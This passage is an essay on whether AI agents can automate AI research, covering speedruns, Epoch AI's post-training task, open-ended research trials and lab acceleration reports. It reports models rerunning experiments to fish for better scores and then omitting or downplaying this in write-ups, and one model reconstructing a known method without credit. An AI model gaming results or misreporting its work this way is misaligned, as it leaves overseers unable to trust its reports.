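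The closest equivalent in AI research is the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people compete to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible. METR (2026) found four records from late 2025 and early 2026 credited to an AI agent alongside a person. The agents made changes such as improving how the program reads memory, and METR judged their contributions "relatively shallow". In all four cases, a team had built the agent specially for this kind of research, much as Sakana AI had built ALE-Agent for contests.

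The company Prime Intellect later tried newer models, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on the speedrun without internet access. The models differed greatly in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. None produced a fundamentally new method. There was a lot of skilful searching, and progress came mainly from new combinations of known techniques, which is roughly what one would expect from the heuristic contests.

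### Inventing a training method

In October 2026, Epoch AI set a harder version of this task, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a new post-training technique, a way of improving a language model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared the results with SDPO, a recent human-developed method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 had seen the SDPO paper, and neither had internet access.

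Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after adjusting for time and excluding gains from lucky reruns. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 reached 2%, effectively no improvement.

Both models reran almost identical experiments to get a better score by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left out its own reruns. A person would therefore have to check everything the models reported, which removes some of the benefit of using them.

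Newer models still didn't fully solve the task, although they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly reconstructing SDPO without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. The models therefore had trouble making a known idea work, as well as coming up with it.

This task had a numerical score, as heuristic contests do, so the lack of a clear target can't explain the failure. The compute needed for each attempt probably matters more. A contest program takes seconds to score, whereas training a language model uses many GPU-hours and gives a noisy result. If one run took 30 GPU-hours, the whole budget would cover only 100 runs, so an agent would have to choose its experiments well.

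SDPO, the human method, is a demanding standard, though, because researchers publish the ideas that worked. Most human teams with the same budget would probably fail to match it too. Epoch AI has also tried only one method so far. Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research, which could explain part of its 2% result if the limit applied in this test.

### Two unpublished questions

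Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents projects with no score. They took the central questions of two papers that were not yet public and asked the papers' authors to grade the agents' work. One paper was about the structure of language models' personas and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model for tables has changed in character. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 of model use and extra money for GPUs.

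The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments without human help. The original authors still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper on tables, objected that the agent had tested a few signals inside the model, found nothing and concluded that no useful signal could exist.

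Both agents started with reasonable ideas, similar to the original authors', but dropped them after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. It spent $1,130 of its $3,000, and the other agent spent $1,235. Copies of the model acting as reviewers rejected every draft, often for faults the human graders also named. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and neither started again with a new approach.

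Before the experiments, Kirgis and colleagues asked 12 collaborators what they expected. One of them skipped some of the questions.

| Possible result | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A paper good enough for at least a "weak accept" | Median 30% | No |
| Some findings that interest the original authors | Median 60% | Yes |
| Agent gets stuck in errors it can't resolve | 9 of 11 expected it | No |
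| Agent takes shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid | 10 of 12 expected it | Yes |
| Agent cherry-picks results | 7 of 11 expected it | No |

The collaborators predicted the agents' failures of judgement well but were too pessimistic about their engineering. They also expected more dishonesty than Kirgis and colleagues found. The agents gave up attractive claims when the data didn't support them. Epoch AI's agents did the opposite, perhaps because they had a score to raise.

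Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Some of the researchers openly acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But a second attempt at the question about tables, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in similar ways. Sol did find real data, but it used up its $3,000 in just over two days, before it had properly tested its best idea.

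### What the laboratories report

AI companies describe a much larger role for AI in their own research. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Anthropic also said in June that people made a single-digit percentage of directional decisions, according to The Decoder. That figure is difficult to interpret because a count of decisions gives the choice of the next small experiment the same weight as the choice of the whole research programme.

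Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued that eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research, though some of his colleagues disagree. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times faster, a project takes 1/2 + 1/16 of the original time, so the researcher works only about 1.8 times as fast.

Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI advertised GPT-5.6 Sol as having saved its researchers several weeks by helping to post-train a smaller model, Luna. Yet OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places none of the GPT-5.6 models at its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Both statements can be true if Sol can carry out a long, well-understood procedure but can't yet replace the people who design new ones.

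The strongest evidence that AI speeds up research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had access to internal data and concluded that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, probably mostly because of AI. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from about 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well that evidence supports the conclusion.

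In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated what it would take to double the pace of AI progress. Progress comes partly from more computing and partly from better methods. If each had contributed half and computing kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast. Cotra then assumed that researchers' labour and computing for experiments matter equally, so labour would have to rise with the square of the speed-up in methods, or ninefold. She settled on roughly tenfold because each further improvement is harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about twelvefold.

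The close match is less impressive than it looks, because METR's range of 1.3 to 3 gives a labour gain of about 2.6 to 25 under the same assumptions, before any allowance for harder problems. Even the low end would be a large change in how research is done.

These reports are more compatible with the failed experiments than they seem. An agent that can do all the engineering saves researchers a lot of time even if they still choose the questions and throw out bad results. METR also studied models that Anthropic had not released, while Kirgis and colleagues used a public one from several months earlier. They acknowledge that nobody outside the companies knows how much of AI development depends on open-ended questions and how much on improving known scores.

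### What forecasters used instead

Forecasters of automated AI research have made little use of programming contests. In May 2026, *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) based its argument on skills that AI researchers need, such as replicating published results, and on the growing amount of work that they hand over to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on automation and projected that an AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027. Others rely on METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete.

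Contests are relevant to the automation of research mainly because some tests of research engineering use their format. One of these, MLE-Bench, consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. In July, METR (2026) proposed a way to summarise an agent's ability on optimisation problems of this kind.

Such measures have several advantages over a contest rating. Forecasters can relate the length of a task to the labour that AI would save, which they cannot do with a Codeforces rating. The tasks are also closer to what researchers do, and the best of them still distinguish between the leading models, which olympiad problems no longer do.

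Forecasters with more relevant evidence did not necessarily make better forecasts. Ryan Greenblatt, who follows these measures closely, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Mowshowitz thought they should have been less surprised, because the companies had been saying for months that their internal evidence suggested such an acceleration.

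### Which steps of research resemble a contest

Proving a stated conjecture is almost like solving a contest problem. The goal is exact, the proof assistant Lean can check the proof, and a failed attempt uses only computing time. Writing and debugging the code for an experiment is similar, because an agent can see whether the program runs. Given AI's contest results, a forecaster could reasonably have expected it to do well at both.

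Choosing a question has no such check, and AI's results there have been poor. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In Synthetic Sciences' test of 25 machine learning research problems, agents had 12 hours and had to devise their own experiments and measures of success. All five models fell below the target, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026). Models have done better on everyday research work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the two best models met about 65% of the requirements on Epoch AI's own tasks, which include planning research projects.

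How long this gap lasts may depend on how well AI can judge research results. The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiments found most of the serious faults but buried them among minor ones. If such reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could reward a model for papers that pass review, much as they reward programs that pass tests, and open-ended research would become more like a contest. But every draft in those experiments was bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

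Writing a well-received contest round is a better proxy for choosing research questions than any contest result. A setter has to find a problem that nobody has posed before, decide whether it is interesting and judge how hard people will find it. In the 2024 Codeforces discussion, silxi asked about writing such a round as well as winning one, and a commenter thought that an AI able to write one would be ready for some original research. Another commenter doubted that this would require much originality, since an AI could disguise old problems in new stories, and suggested a stricter test in which nobody complains afterwards about having seen the problems before.
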